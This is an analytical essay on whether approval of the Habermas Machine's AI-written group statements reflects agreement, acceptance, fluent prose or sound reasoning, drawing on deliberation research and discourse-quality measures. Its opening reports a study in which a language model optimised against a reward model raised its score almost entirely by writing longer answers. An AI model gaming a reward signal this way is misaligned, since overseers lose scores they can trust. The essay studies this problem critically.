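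A reward model can greatly exaggerate a preference for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues trained one on the human judges' comparisons. It predicted the judges' choices only 61.5% of the time, but its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. When they trained a language model to earn high scores from it, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words), and only about 2% of the improvement in score came from anything other than the added length.

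They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The model trained this way beat the original in 56% of comparisons, close to the 58% for ordinary training. The judges were other language models, which may have their own bias towards length, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred its answers as often. Extra length alone wasn't enough to win. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer on average than those from the model trained on the formula.

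The language models in these experiments are now very old, but the problem they illustrate is relevant to the Habermas Machine, which uses a reward model to choose among 16 drafts. Tessler and colleagues cite the work on length and found that length influenced their own participants' rankings, endorsement ratings and quality ratings. They changed the task over several pilot tests to get human mediators to write more. The AI's statements were still about 20% longer, but its lead in endorsement remained after they statistically controlled for length.

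Bakker and colleagues tested how well their reward model could predict which of two statements a participant would prefer. It did better than a rule that always chose the longer statement and a rule that chose the statement sharing more words with the participant's own opinion. Length and shared wording therefore did not fully account for participants' preferences. Other features of style could still be part of what the model learned, because the researchers trained it only to predict people's choices.

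### Knowing that a machine wrote it

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a statement could also raise or lower their ratings. In the Habermas Machine studies, participants knew that an algorithm had generated the group statements, so mistaking the machine for a wise human chair can't explain their approval. Some may have rated the statements generously because they expected a machine to be impartial. Tessler and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some people object on principle to a computer generating political ideas. They cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

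When every statement has the same kind of author, participants' attitudes towards that kind of author may raise or lower all the ratings together, which matters little for comparing statements. In the comparison with human mediators, these attitudes could have shifted the 56% preference in either direction if participants recognised the machine's statement. None of the researchers' seven evaluation experiments was designed to vary the stated author of the same text, so we don't know how much to adjust the 56% figure.

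Telling people about the author may not remove the influence of wording. In another study, Zhang and Schwarz told participants that the number in each claim was arbitrary and came from their own zip code. Participants had no good reason to think the writer had chosen the number to inform them, but they were still more likely to accept claims with familiar combinations of words. Similarly, Ruth could know that a language model had produced a phrase and still find that it sounded right. An experiment on policy statements might turn out differently, because a label saying "written by AI" could make readers suspicious in a way that a zip code doesn't.

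### Different statements from the same machine

Fluent wording is a weaker explanation for approval when a machine writes all the statements and participants still strongly prefer some of them. In one example from Bakker and colleagues, four participants considered whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban and one supported it. The full system wrote that people should be free to make their own decisions in a private space. The three opponents agreed with this to some degree, and the supporter somewhat disagreed. An unmodified language model, given only some examples to imitate, wrote a statement supporting a ban. The supporter agreed with it and the three opponents disagreed. Both statements were short and easy to follow, so the participants seem to have responded to what they proposed.

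This is only one example, but the study also compared two systems that used drafts from the same fine-tuned model. In the full system, the reward model picked one of 16 drafts, while the simpler version used a draft without any selection. Participants agreed more with the selected drafts. The full system also received unanimous support in 40.8% of the divided rounds, compared with 31.9% for the simpler version.

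General writing ability can't explain this gap, because the same model wrote for both systems. But the selection might have favoured better prose as well as better compromises. Bakker and colleagues noticed that the full system also received more ratings of "excellent quality", and acknowledge that its statements may have been more sensible or better written in general.

The researchers also tried a language model with about one-fiftieth as many parameters. They fine-tuned it on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, and used a small reward model to select from its drafts. It beat the large unmodified model about 75% of the time. This would be surprising if participants mainly rewarded fluency, since larger models normally write more smoothly, but the fine-tuning had probably taught the small model to imitate the kind of prose participants liked.

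Tessler and colleagues' critique-exclusion experiment is a better test because it varied the information the machine had about the group. They ran it to find out whether members preferred revised statements only because they had put effort into criticising the earlier ones. A new sample of 245 people in 50 groups wrote opinions and critiques as usual, then judged statements from a Habermas Machine that had received their critiques and from one that had not. Members had put in the same effort whichever statement they were judging, and the same system wrote both kinds. Groups ranked the statements that took account of the critiques higher, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for length (b = 0.34, SE = 0.12).

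If this coefficient is on the same scale as those for endorsement and quality in the comparison with human mediators, the odds of preferring the statement were about 1.4 times as high when the machine had seen the critiques. That would turn an even chance into about 58%. Letting the machine read what members disliked would then have made about as much difference as having the machine rather than an amateur write the statement.

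Critiques can be about wording too. Dev might complain that the draft ignores 16-year-old taxpayers, or that it uses four sentences where two would do. A machine given the second complaint can improve its prose without changing its proposal, and the control for length would only partly account for this. Most participants presumably had more to say about the issue than about the style. The researchers have released their data, so someone could sort the critiques into those about substance and those about wording, and see which did more to raise approval.

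### Members whose opinions the machine never saw

Bakker and colleagues had already run a test that avoids this problem, because it compared different people's ratings of the same text. In groups of five, they sometimes gave the model only three or four of the members' opinions, without telling anyone. All five members then rated the resulting statement. Members whose opinions were left out read the same sentences as those whose opinions were included, so better prose couldn't explain any difference between their ratings.

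The researchers wanted to know whether the model was using the group's opinions or just writing statements that almost anyone would like. On the seven-point agreement scale, members whose opinions were included in the model's input rated the statements 0.47 points higher than members whose opinions were left out (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). The gap in quality ratings was only 0.10, and its interval (−0.05 to 0.25) included zero. The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (p = 0.0036).

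Half a point is a fairly large difference, because about half of the rounds began without any disagreement and many of the people left out therefore lost very little. If Ruth's opinion was missing but another member had made the same argument, the statement could still represent her quite well. The gap would probably be wider for people whose view nobody else in the group shared.

Dev probably agreed with the statement more than Ruth did because it said more of what he believed. Wording could still explain the gap in one way, since fluency depends partly on the reader. Dev may find the statement easier to read because it contains his own phrases, and research on repetition suggests that this could make it seem more convincing. But if he had found it noticeably easier to read, we would expect him to rate it as better written too, and the quality ratings barely differed.

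Neither this test nor the critique-exclusion experiment can measure how much good prose raises approval overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members whose opinions the model saw rate a statement 5.6 and the others rate it 5.1. If a plainly written version of the same proposal would have received 5.0 and 4.5, good prose has added 0.6 points to both groups' ratings. The gap between the groups is 0.5 either way, so the test would give the same result however much the prose mattered. In the critique-exclusion experiment, the same model wrote the statements in both conditions, so any advantage from its usual style would also cancel out.

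This advantage would not cancel out when the machine is compared with the human mediators, because both the proposals and the prose changed with the writer. If Colin's statement lost, his compromise may have been less acceptable, or he may have expressed a good compromise awkwardly. Third-party raters judged the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but Tessler and colleagues report a single figure for both qualities. Clarity depends mostly on wording and informativeness mainly on content, so the figure doesn't separate the two explanations. The machine's statements win more approval when they fit the group better, but its prose could still account for most of its lead over human writers, or hardly any of it. To find out, researchers would have to put the human mediators' proposals into the machine's prose and ask groups to choose again.

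## Whether approval shows agreement or only acceptance

A group statement can suit a group very well even if no member believes all of it. Stalnaker's account of conversation in *Common Ground* (2002) explains how. He defines accepting a proposition as treating it as true for some reason. The simplest reason is that you believe it, but people also presume that a defendant is innocent to keep a trial fair, or grant a point for the sake of argument.

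Stalnaker imagines Alice telling Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man's glass contains mineral water, but he lets the mistake pass because the drink doesn't matter to the conversation. Alice may also know that it's water, and have said "martini" only because she thought Bob believed it was one. They can then talk as if the man were drinking a martini, though neither of them believes it. Members of a group might similarly approve a gradual change to the voting age because each thinks the others want one.

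For Stalnaker, something is common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purposes of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, and so on. Morrissey and Boswell (2020), in *Finding common ground*, propose this as a standard for judging democratic deliberation. They say that theorists have given up on consensus, and that the usual replacements are of little help in evaluating what real groups do. Tessler and colleagues borrow the idea, and say that a group that finds common ground has agreed on a pool of information that can inform later proposals.

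The Habermas Machine's endorsement question doesn't quite measure common ground in Stalnaker's sense. It asks whether participants personally agree, which is closer to asking what they believe than what they accept. Common ground also requires members to know that the others accept the statement. The published procedure returns the winning statement to the group but doesn't mention showing members one another's ratings. Five high ratings given in private therefore don't yet make the statement common ground, though announcing them might.

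### Three routes to the same rating

Suppose that the three members of Ruth's group other than Ruth and Dev all rate the invented statement "somewhat agree".

Amina believes local elections are the right place to start, and she would say so to a friend who had never heard of the group.

Tom would rather lower the voting age to 17 for every election, but he accepts the group's statement because it is close enough and the group needs something to send to the council. If the council asked for his own opinion, he would go back to arguing for 17.

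Grace wants to keep the voting age at 18. But everyone had a say and most of the group wanted a change, so she thinks she ought to support the result. She would withdraw her support if she learned that the mediator had ignored two people's opinions. The same news might annoy Amina, but it wouldn't change her view of local elections.

The ratings don't separate these people, and other methods may not always separate them either. *The Limits of Acceptance* (Keiser, 2020) surveys several ways of making Stalnaker's notion of acceptance precise and argues that none gives a clear, non-circular way of checking his theory's predictions. Researchers who study approval could have the same problem if they label any puzzling rating "acceptance" after the fact. To avoid it, they would need to say in advance what people who merely accept a statement will do differently from people who believe it.

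### Settled disagreement

Tessler and colleagues allow for members like Grace when they say that an endorsement may reflect a "settled disagreement". They say this in reply to the worry that agreement may not be a desirable goal, and they add that participants may still hold different views after deliberation. This is a sensible reply, but it makes the endorsement ratings weaker evidence for their other claim, that participants converged on a shared perspective, so they need separate evidence for that claim.

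Settling a disagreement can still be an achievement. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, argue that people can keep their different values, beliefs and preferences while reaching a "meta-consensus", an agreement about the disagreement itself. Ruth and Dev would have a normative meta-consensus if each recognised the other's values as legitimate, and an epistemic one if each found the other's factual beliefs credible. They would have a preference meta-consensus if they agreed on what the options are and how they relate to one another.

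Agreement about how the options are ordered can make a group's choice much easier. Suppose everyone in Ruth's group places the options on the same line, from no change, through votes at 16 in local elections, to votes at 16 in all elections. Each member has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. If the five members vote on the options two at a time, the favourite of the member in the middle will beat every alternative, and the majorities can't form a cycle. This gives the group a stable way to choose even though Ruth and Dev still want opposite things.

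Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, go further and treat meta-consensus as something authentic deliberation ought to produce. An endorsement rating is a poor measure of it, because Ruth could come to see Dev's case as reasonable and still "somewhat disagree" with the statement. The researchers could instead ask her whether a sensible person might hold Dev's view.

### How far opinions moved

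Changes in participants' positions are better evidence of agreement than their ratings of a text, because positions concern the issue itself. Participants gave their positions before the first round and again after the last. Tessler and colleagues then calculated a group agreement score, the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five scores 20 points if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous.

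The score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main groups of studies, or about 8 on average. The score rises by 40 points when one member switches sides and turns a 3–2 split into 4–1, so the average would rise by 8 if this happened in one group out of five and nothing changed in the others. In the first set of studies, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. These changes are modest for each group but quite large for a text-based exercise of 15 minutes per question.

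Some of this convergence could have happened without a mediator, just from members learning what the others thought. To check, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Average agreement in these groups fell by half a point, which is well within the range of chance, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

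Results from ordinary deliberation show why a comparison group mattered. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports on two online deliberative polls covering 32 countries, with 6,342 and 1,529 participants. The control groups, who only answered the surveys, consistently moved closer together. Participants who deliberated converged on some issues and moved apart on others. Convergence therefore doesn't prove that deliberation took place. The opinion-exposure groups answered the same position questions twice without converging, so repeated questioning probably doesn't explain the Habermas Machine's result.

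*Beyond Polarization* also measures "opinion mixing", or how much participants change places in their level of agreement. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on whether, in each pair of participants, the one who agreed more with a proposal beforehand still agrees more afterwards. If Ruth and Dev persuaded each other completely, they would swap places, and the group would be as divided as before. Deliberation produced more mixing than surveys alone on 97% of the questions in the larger poll and 93% in the smaller one. The group agreement score can't detect mixing, so some people in the opinion-exposure groups may have changed their minds even though agreement stayed level.

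The mediated groups also wrote critiques and worked towards a joint text, while the opinion-exposure groups did neither. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper on how discussion can homogenise or polarise a group, notes that conscious collective decision-making may alter a discussion's effects. Members may have compromised because the task called for a common position, in which case the same would have happened with any competent mediator. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in an exploratory analysis of the rounds that human mediators won, which had no critique phase. They suggest that the process of mediation may matter more than anything special about the AI.

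The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected where the other members had started. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift their views. But people who had already shifted, perhaps while reading the drafts, may then have liked the statement more. Either way, endorsement seems to be connected to what at least some participants believe. In a third event, with 617 people in 116 groups, *Beyond Polarization* similarly found that the support people expressed in discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinions shifted afterwards.

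### Moving together across groups

The virtual citizens' assembly gives a different kind of evidence, because all its groups discussed the same nine questions. If members simply drifted towards whatever their own group favoured, positions that were unpopular in the assembly as a whole should generally have lost support. Some gained it instead:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
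| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The increase on asylum is the most interesting because it turned a 39% minority of the assembly into a slight majority. A drift towards the local majority wouldn't obviously produce that, though some participants were presumably neutral, so the opposition may not have been much larger than 39%. Arguments seem to have changed people's minds, and the shifts don't all favour one political party.

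These were exploratory analyses, and Tessler and colleagues describe the evidence on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero as more marginal. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings wasn't statistically significant. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine.

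### No change of view, but a preferred statement

In a survey at the end of each round, participants said that their view had moved closer to the group opinion in 30.1% of rounds, changed in some other way in 4.6%, and stayed the same in 60.3%. Yet when the researchers asked which text best expressed their current perspective, participants chose the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%.

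If both figures cover the same rounds, at least 26.9% of the responses combined no change of view with a preference for the group statement, because 60.3% and 66.6% add up to 126.9%. The overlap could be as high as 60.3%. Even at the minimum, 45% of the people who reported no change would have thought the group's text expressed their perspective better than their own did.

This needn't be a contradiction. Participants wrote their opinions quickly, in an average of 65 words. Dev might find that the group statement expresses what he always thought, with a better argument than the one about tax. In that case his view hasn't changed, and his approval shows genuine agreement. Someone else's view might have changed slightly without their noticing, so the position ratings are useful alongside people's own reports.

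The overlap is harder to explain by acceptance alone. Tom accepts the statement so that the group has something to send, but that gives him no reason to call it the best expression of his own perspective. If he took the question literally, he would choose the paragraph he wrote about 17-year-olds. The 66.6% is therefore some evidence against the idea that most participants only accepted the statement.

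The evidence is limited because participants apparently couldn't reply that neither text was any good, since the two answers account for practically everyone. A hurried paragraph is easy to improve on, and the group statement may have won because it was more complete or better written. The overlap also can't show that the machine persuaded these participants, because they said nothing had changed. Many may have agreed with the majority from the start, in which case the machine only had to write down what they already thought.

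### Members in the minority

The difference between agreeing and accepting matters most for people like Ruth, whose side is losing. About 77% of rounds in the main studies began with some disagreement. To find out how much weight the statements gave each side, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to turn every opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers. For each question, they drew a line between a sentence rejecting the proposal and a sentence affirming it, then measured where each text fell along that line. They then found which weighted average of the members' opinions best matched the group statement.

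People with minority views made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a total weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. Dividing each side's weight by its share of the group shows that each minority member then counted for about 1.4 times as much as each majority member. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts criticism from the minority, and the machine then revises the statement slightly in the minority's favor.

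This measure only places a text somewhere between "no" and "yes". A revised statement could move towards Ruth's side by proposing a slower timetable while leaving out her reason for objecting. The measure is also rough, since the placement of participants' opinions correlated with their position ratings at 0.64, which means the ratings account for only about 41% of the variation in placement.

While the statements moved towards the minority, participants tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of studies, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Ruth may have changed her position because the revised statement answered her objection, or because she felt it was her turn to concede something after the group had accommodated her doubt. Her rating and her new position would be the same in both cases.

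Tessler and colleagues tested whether people moved towards the majority simply because they had read a lot of text supporting it. Groups that saw a higher proportion of majority-leaning statements didn't shift significantly more towards the majority. The researchers conclude that the contents of the statements caused the shift. The test doesn't establish this, because a participant may learn from one statement that she is outnumbered, and reading more like it would then have no further effect.

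Averages can hide members who don't come round. In these two invented groups, 1 means "strongly disagree" and 7 means "strongly agree":

| Ratings from five members | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 7, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5.2 | 1 |

Two groups can give a statement the same average rating even if everyone in one group can at least live with it, while in the other four people are pleased and one rejects it completely. Designers who report only the average would treat the two groups as equally successful. They could avoid this by also reporting the lowest rating in each group, or the share of groups in which nobody disagrees.

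Participants who object may also drop out before they are counted. The LessWrong explainer *Habermas Machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the machine proposed that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout, a compromise that no participant had suggested. Four of the five members came to oppose fines for people who don't vote. The fifth had stopped taking part by the critique phase and still dissented at the end. Tessler and colleagues report their unanimity figures only for rounds with all five members present before and after. This is reasonable for measuring change, but if unhappy members are more likely to drop out, the figures will make groups look more united than they were.

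### Having a say and going along with others

Grace supports the statement because she thinks the process was fair. Psychologists have good evidence that people respond to procedures this way. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) set goals for students doing a task and let some of them comment first. Those students thought the procedure was fairer than students with no say did, and so did even those who could comment only after the experimenter had announced the decision.

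The Habermas Machine gives every member two chances to speak, so some of the approval for its statements could come simply from having had a say. That doesn't explain all of the approval, because in the critique-exclusion experiment, members who had all written critiques still preferred statements that used those critiques to statements that didn't. Having a say may have raised the ratings of both kinds of statement, and the experiment can't show by how much.

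Pressure to conform is probably weaker in AI-mediated deliberation than in a face-to-face meeting. Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out that participants never interact directly and needn't have their names attached to their views, which should make them more willing to say what they think. A participant can give a statement the lowest rating without facing anyone's visible disapproval.

Privacy doesn't remove every kind of conformity. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes going along with others to win their approval from treating their answers as evidence. In its experiment, people matched lines by length after learning that the rest of the group had chosen a wrong answer. People who answered anonymously went along with the group less often than people who answered face to face, but they still sometimes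 did. Ruth could likewise take the others' views as a reason to doubt her own, which is reasonable if they know things she doesn't. Her rating would then be an honest report of a less certain belief.

Politeness is a smaller worry in these studies, since few people feel a need to be polite to an algorithm. Participants might still have wanted to please the researchers, which would raise all the ratings together. In the comparison with human mediators, who were fellow participants, politeness should, if anything, have favored the humans, provided that the others could tell which statement was theirs.

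### Whether approval lasts

People who believe a statement should usually still agree with it next month, unless they learn something new. People who only accept it may stop once acceptance no longer serves their purpose. The Habermas Machine studies provide very little evidence on whether opinion shifts last, because participants gave their final positions at the end of the same one-hour session. Even for the first of the three questions, that was only about half an hour after the discussion ended, with two further discussions in between.

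The virtual citizens' assembly met once a week for three weeks, but it discussed three new questions each time. The researchers could have asked the first week's questions again in the third week. If support for reducing the prison population had stayed near 75%, that would have been good evidence that people had changed their minds. If it had fallen back to 60%, it would look more like people had temporarily gone along with the group.

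Tessler and colleagues treat long-term acceptance as an open question in their 2026 paper. They note that people may support a policy in principle and still fail to carry it out if they don't trust one another, and that discussion through a private mediator does little to build trust. Grace's support is especially vulnerable because she is relying on the others to have taken part in good faith and has never spoken to any of them.

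Nothing in these studies depended on the members' ratings either, apart from the human mediators' bonuses. If the council were about to adopt the statement, Tom might read the words "local elections first" more carefully, and Ruth might organise against it. People may be more willing to approve a compromise when it won't affect them.

Economists have ways to measure approval in money. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) study deliberation with a three-round group dictator game. In a dictator game, one side decides how to divide a sum of money with another side that has no say. A similar design could test a mediator's statements. If five people all endorsed a paragraph saying that their group should give away half of its money, the experimenter could then let each of them decide in private how much of their own share to give.

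## Whether approval follows the quality of reasoning

If participants approve of group statements because the reasoning is good, approval should rise and fall with its quality. Testing this requires a measure of reasoning that doesn't depend on whether participants like the statements. Political scientists have developed a measure of how people argue and another of whether their preferences fit their reasons. Researchers can also give groups a puzzle with a correct answer and count how often everyone agrees on a wrong answer.

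### Scoring what people write

Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003 to assess parliamentary debates, basing it on Habermas's theory of discourse. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) lists its original categories as participation, level of justification, content of justifications, respect and constructive politics. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the index for online chat. This version codes three kinds of respect separately and replaces participation with engagement, which means responding to what others have said.

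Suppose that Ruth's group discusses the voting age in a chat, and Dev has just argued that 16-year-olds who work pay tax. Grace writes "It should stay at 18." Ruth writes:

> Dev makes a good point about 16-year-olds who pay tax. But most people that age have never studied how a council spends its money, so they couldn't judge what they were voting for. Could we agree to give school councils more power instead?

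| Category | Codes | Grace | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 ignores what others said, 1 responds to it | 0 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 no reason, 1 a reason without a clear link to the conclusion, 2 one complete argument, 3 two or more | 0 | 2 |
| Content of justifications | 0 appeals to a group's interests, 1 neutral, 2 appeals to the common good | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for groups | 0 only negative remarks, 1 neutral, 2 something positive | 1 | 1 |
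| Respect for demands | 0 only negative remarks, 1 neutral, 2 something positive | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 ignores them, 1 disparages them, 2 acknowledges them neutrally, 3 values them | 0 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 holds to a position, 1 offers a compromise on a different issue, 2 offers one on this issue | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | 10 |

Grace gives no reason and still gets three points, because a neutral remark earns one point in each of three categories. Some of Ruth's codes are debatable. For example, another coder might treat her remark about what 16-year-olds can't judge as a negative statement about them and give her 0 for respect for groups.

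The index is independent of both approval and factual accuracy. Ruth's score doesn't depend on whether Dev likes her message. If every 16-year-old in the town had studied the council's budget at school, her argument would be wrong but would still get 2 for justification.

The index is hard to apply to the Habermas Machine because engagement and respect for counterarguments show mostly in how people reply to each other, and its participants never do. Researchers could still code the written opinions and critiques, or check whether a group statement gives complete arguments. The closest existing evidence is that third-party raters found the machine's statements more logical than the human mediators'.

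### Comparing reasons with preferences

People can argue carefully and politely without connecting their reasons to their conclusions. Niemeyer and Veri designed the Deliberative Reason Index to detect this. It measures meta-consensus, or agreement about a disagreement, which Niemeyer and Dryzek proposed as a goal of deliberation.

Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements about the issue, and ranks a few policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers then calculate two Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which people place things. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite order. If *r* is the pair's correlation on considerations and *q* is their correlation on preferences, the formula from Niemeyer and colleagues, as Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative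 Deficit*, gives it, is:

DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ number of pairs) × (sum of |*r* − *q*| over all pairs)

Here are three pairs from Ruth's group, with invented correlations:

| Pair | Considerations (*r*) | Preferences (*q*) | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina and Tom | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ruth and Grace | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Ruth and Dev | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Amina and Tom have fairly similar reasons and preferences, so they get a high score. Ruth and Grace both want to keep the voting age at 18, but Ruth worries about whether 16-year-olds are ready, and Grace wants to keep election campaigns out of schools. Because they don't share reasons, their score is negative. Ruth and Dev disagree about nearly everything, but their preferences differ about as much as their reasons do, so they score as well as Amina and Tom.

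Approval could give the opposite result for two of these pairs. A statement recommending that the age stay at 18 would please both Ruth and Grace, but probably no statement would fully please both Ruth and Dev. A designer who looked only at endorsement ratings would call the first pair a success and the second a failure.

It isn't obvious that Ruth and Grace are doing anything wrong, though. John Rawls hoped that people with different moral and religious outlooks could support the same political principles, each from their own point of view, which he called an overlapping consensus. A group that achieved this could have a low Deliberative Reason Index, because its members would agree much more about what to do than about why. A low score therefore shows that members don't have the same reasons, but it doesn't show whether they should.

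A high score can also be meaningless. If two people answer at random, both correlations may be close to zero, so the gap between them is small. A pair with correlations of 0.05 and −0.05 would score 0.8, the same as Amina and Tom. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026) simulated random answers using a version of the index that correlates each consideration with each policy option across people. The average score was about 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100.

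Veri's correction gives weak correlations less weight, which lowers these averages to 0.13 and −0.09. The formula in the working paper can't be exactly what produced these results, because it applies the weight to the gap, and shrinking a gap raises the score. The simulations presumably applied the weight to the pair's consistency instead.

Changes during a deliberation are easier to interpret than single scores. In a Swiss case in Winterthur, the uncorrected index rose from 0.22 to 0.54 among 16 participants. In another Swiss case, on health costs, it rose from 0.26 to 0.27 among 56. The health costs participants may have enjoyed the process just as much as those in Winterthur, but the process did little to align their reasons and preferences.

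The Habermas Machine studies can't supply such a score, because participants gave a position on one claim and didn't rate a common list of considerations or rank several options. Adding these tasks would take a lot of work. According to Flechtner's 2025 thesis, researchers usually draw the statements for such a list from long interviews and a large survey of the media, and have no standard way of doing it. A questionnaire with 30 considerations, answered twice, could also take longer than the 15-minute discussion.

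Polished and respectful argument doesn't guarantee that a group reasons together. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents argued about as well as people do by procedural standards, but their Deliberative Reason Index rose only slightly, and mainly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. They also began with about a third of the diversity of views in human assemblies. We can't assume that human groups would show the same pattern.

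Flechtner lists the Habermas Machine among systems built on implicit trust in AI to combine different perspectives. This is only partly fair, because although the model combines the perspectives, people supply them and can criticise and reject the result.

### An experiment on reflecting before a discussion

Li and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could improve a discussion without taking part in it. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed data from 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by the police, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters.

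After reading a short neutral briefing, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

- Some talked to a chatbot about their view. The researchers had told it to stay neutral, help people separate what they knew from what they assumed, and get them to think about how an opponent might reason.
- Some wrote answers to the same questions on their own.
- Some watched an irrelevant video.

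Each group of three then chatted by text for ten minutes, with no AI involved. A language model coded every relevant message with the seven-category index, and the researchers averaged the scores for each group.

Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than groups who had watched the video (d = 0.31) and 0.19 points higher than groups who had written alone (d = 0.27). Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference compared with the video (d = 0.05).

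The gains are modest, and the comparison with writing is the less certain of the two. When the researchers weighted each member equally instead of each message, that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (d = 0.23, p = 0.054).

We also can't tell exactly what improved. Li and colleagues suggest that better justifications, more effort to build consensus and more respect for counterarguments may have driven the gain. But they made 21 comparisons across the seven categories without correcting for the number of tests, and only one was significant, which is about what chance alone would produce.

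The benefit came almost entirely from groups with members on both sides of the issue, where the chatbot groups beat the video groups by d = 0.38. In groups whose members didn't hold opposing views, the difference was close to zero (d = 0.04).

### How reliable the AI's scoring is

The gain in discourse quality depends on a language model's judgement of more than 10,000 messages. The model, Google's Gemma 4, scored each message three times. Li and colleagues compared these scores with one another, with those of another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with those of three human raters for each of 108 messages. This table shows the correlations for single messages, where 1 would be perfect:

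| Category | Gemma with itself | Gemma with Gemini | Gemma with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Level of justification | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Content of justifications | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Respect for groups | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Respect for demands | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Constructive politics | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
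| Total score | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Gemma is much more consistent with itself than with people. It is fairly good at recognising a complete argument, but its scores for respect for groups are almost uncorrelated with the human raters' scores. Gemma and the human raters still gave the same code 73% of the time, because most messages say nothing positive or negative about a group. The low correlation means that they usually disagree about which messages do say something positive or negative.

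Gemma's total score was within one point of the human raters' on only 48% of messages, so the score of a single message is a poor basis for judging Ruth. Group averages are more reliable because each group wrote about 20 relevant messages, and random errors partly cancel out. Gemma's group averages correlated at 0.88 with Gemini's.

Random errors would also tend to hide a real difference between the conditions rather than create a false one. A bias towards one condition would be more serious, and it is possible here because Gemma also ran the reflection chats. Participants might have picked up phrases or habits of argument from Gemma that Gemma then rated highly. Gemini's agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Flechtner cites research in which AI judges agreed with one another about surface features and missed the substance. An AI judge could be as susceptible to fluent wording as a human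 participant.

Li and colleagues also report that Gemma and the human raters agreed on whether a message was relevant 93.5% of the time, more often than the human raters agreed with each other (84.3%). This comparison unfairly favors Gemma, because the 93.5% is agreement between two majority votes, while the 84.3% required three individual raters to all agree, which is harder.

Other researchers are more optimistic about automated scoring. Puschmann and colleagues (*Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, 2026) tested several openly available models on German-language comments about climate change on X, then applied the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and efficiency to 64,223 comments. They conclude that such models can reliably detect storytelling and emotion as well as rationality and civility. Their results also show why a single quality score can mislead, since public figures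 were more civil and rational but other users responded to one another more.

### What participants reported

After the discussion, Li and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that it had included a wide range of perspectives, that they had learned something new, that they could express their views fully, and that they had felt heard and respected. These questions resemble the satisfaction surveys that designers of AI mediators use. But Li and colleagues don't report how the ratings compared across the three conditions, so we don't know whether satisfaction rose along with discourse quality.

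The improvement barely showed in participants' other answers. After the discussion, people in all three conditions gave similar answers to most questions about their own attitudes and understanding. Those who had talked to the chatbot reported more empathy with opponents than those who had written alone (d = 0.15), but the difference from the video condition wasn't statistically significant.

How well people felt they understood the policy was a poor guide to how well they argued. Participants who wrote alone rated their understanding lower than those who watched the video (d = −0.21 after the discussion), but their discussions were of about the same quality. In their written reflections, 42% of those who wrote alone admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 21.5% of those who talked to the chatbot. People who admitted a gap felt they understood the policy less well, but the overall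 quality of their messages wasn't significantly lower.

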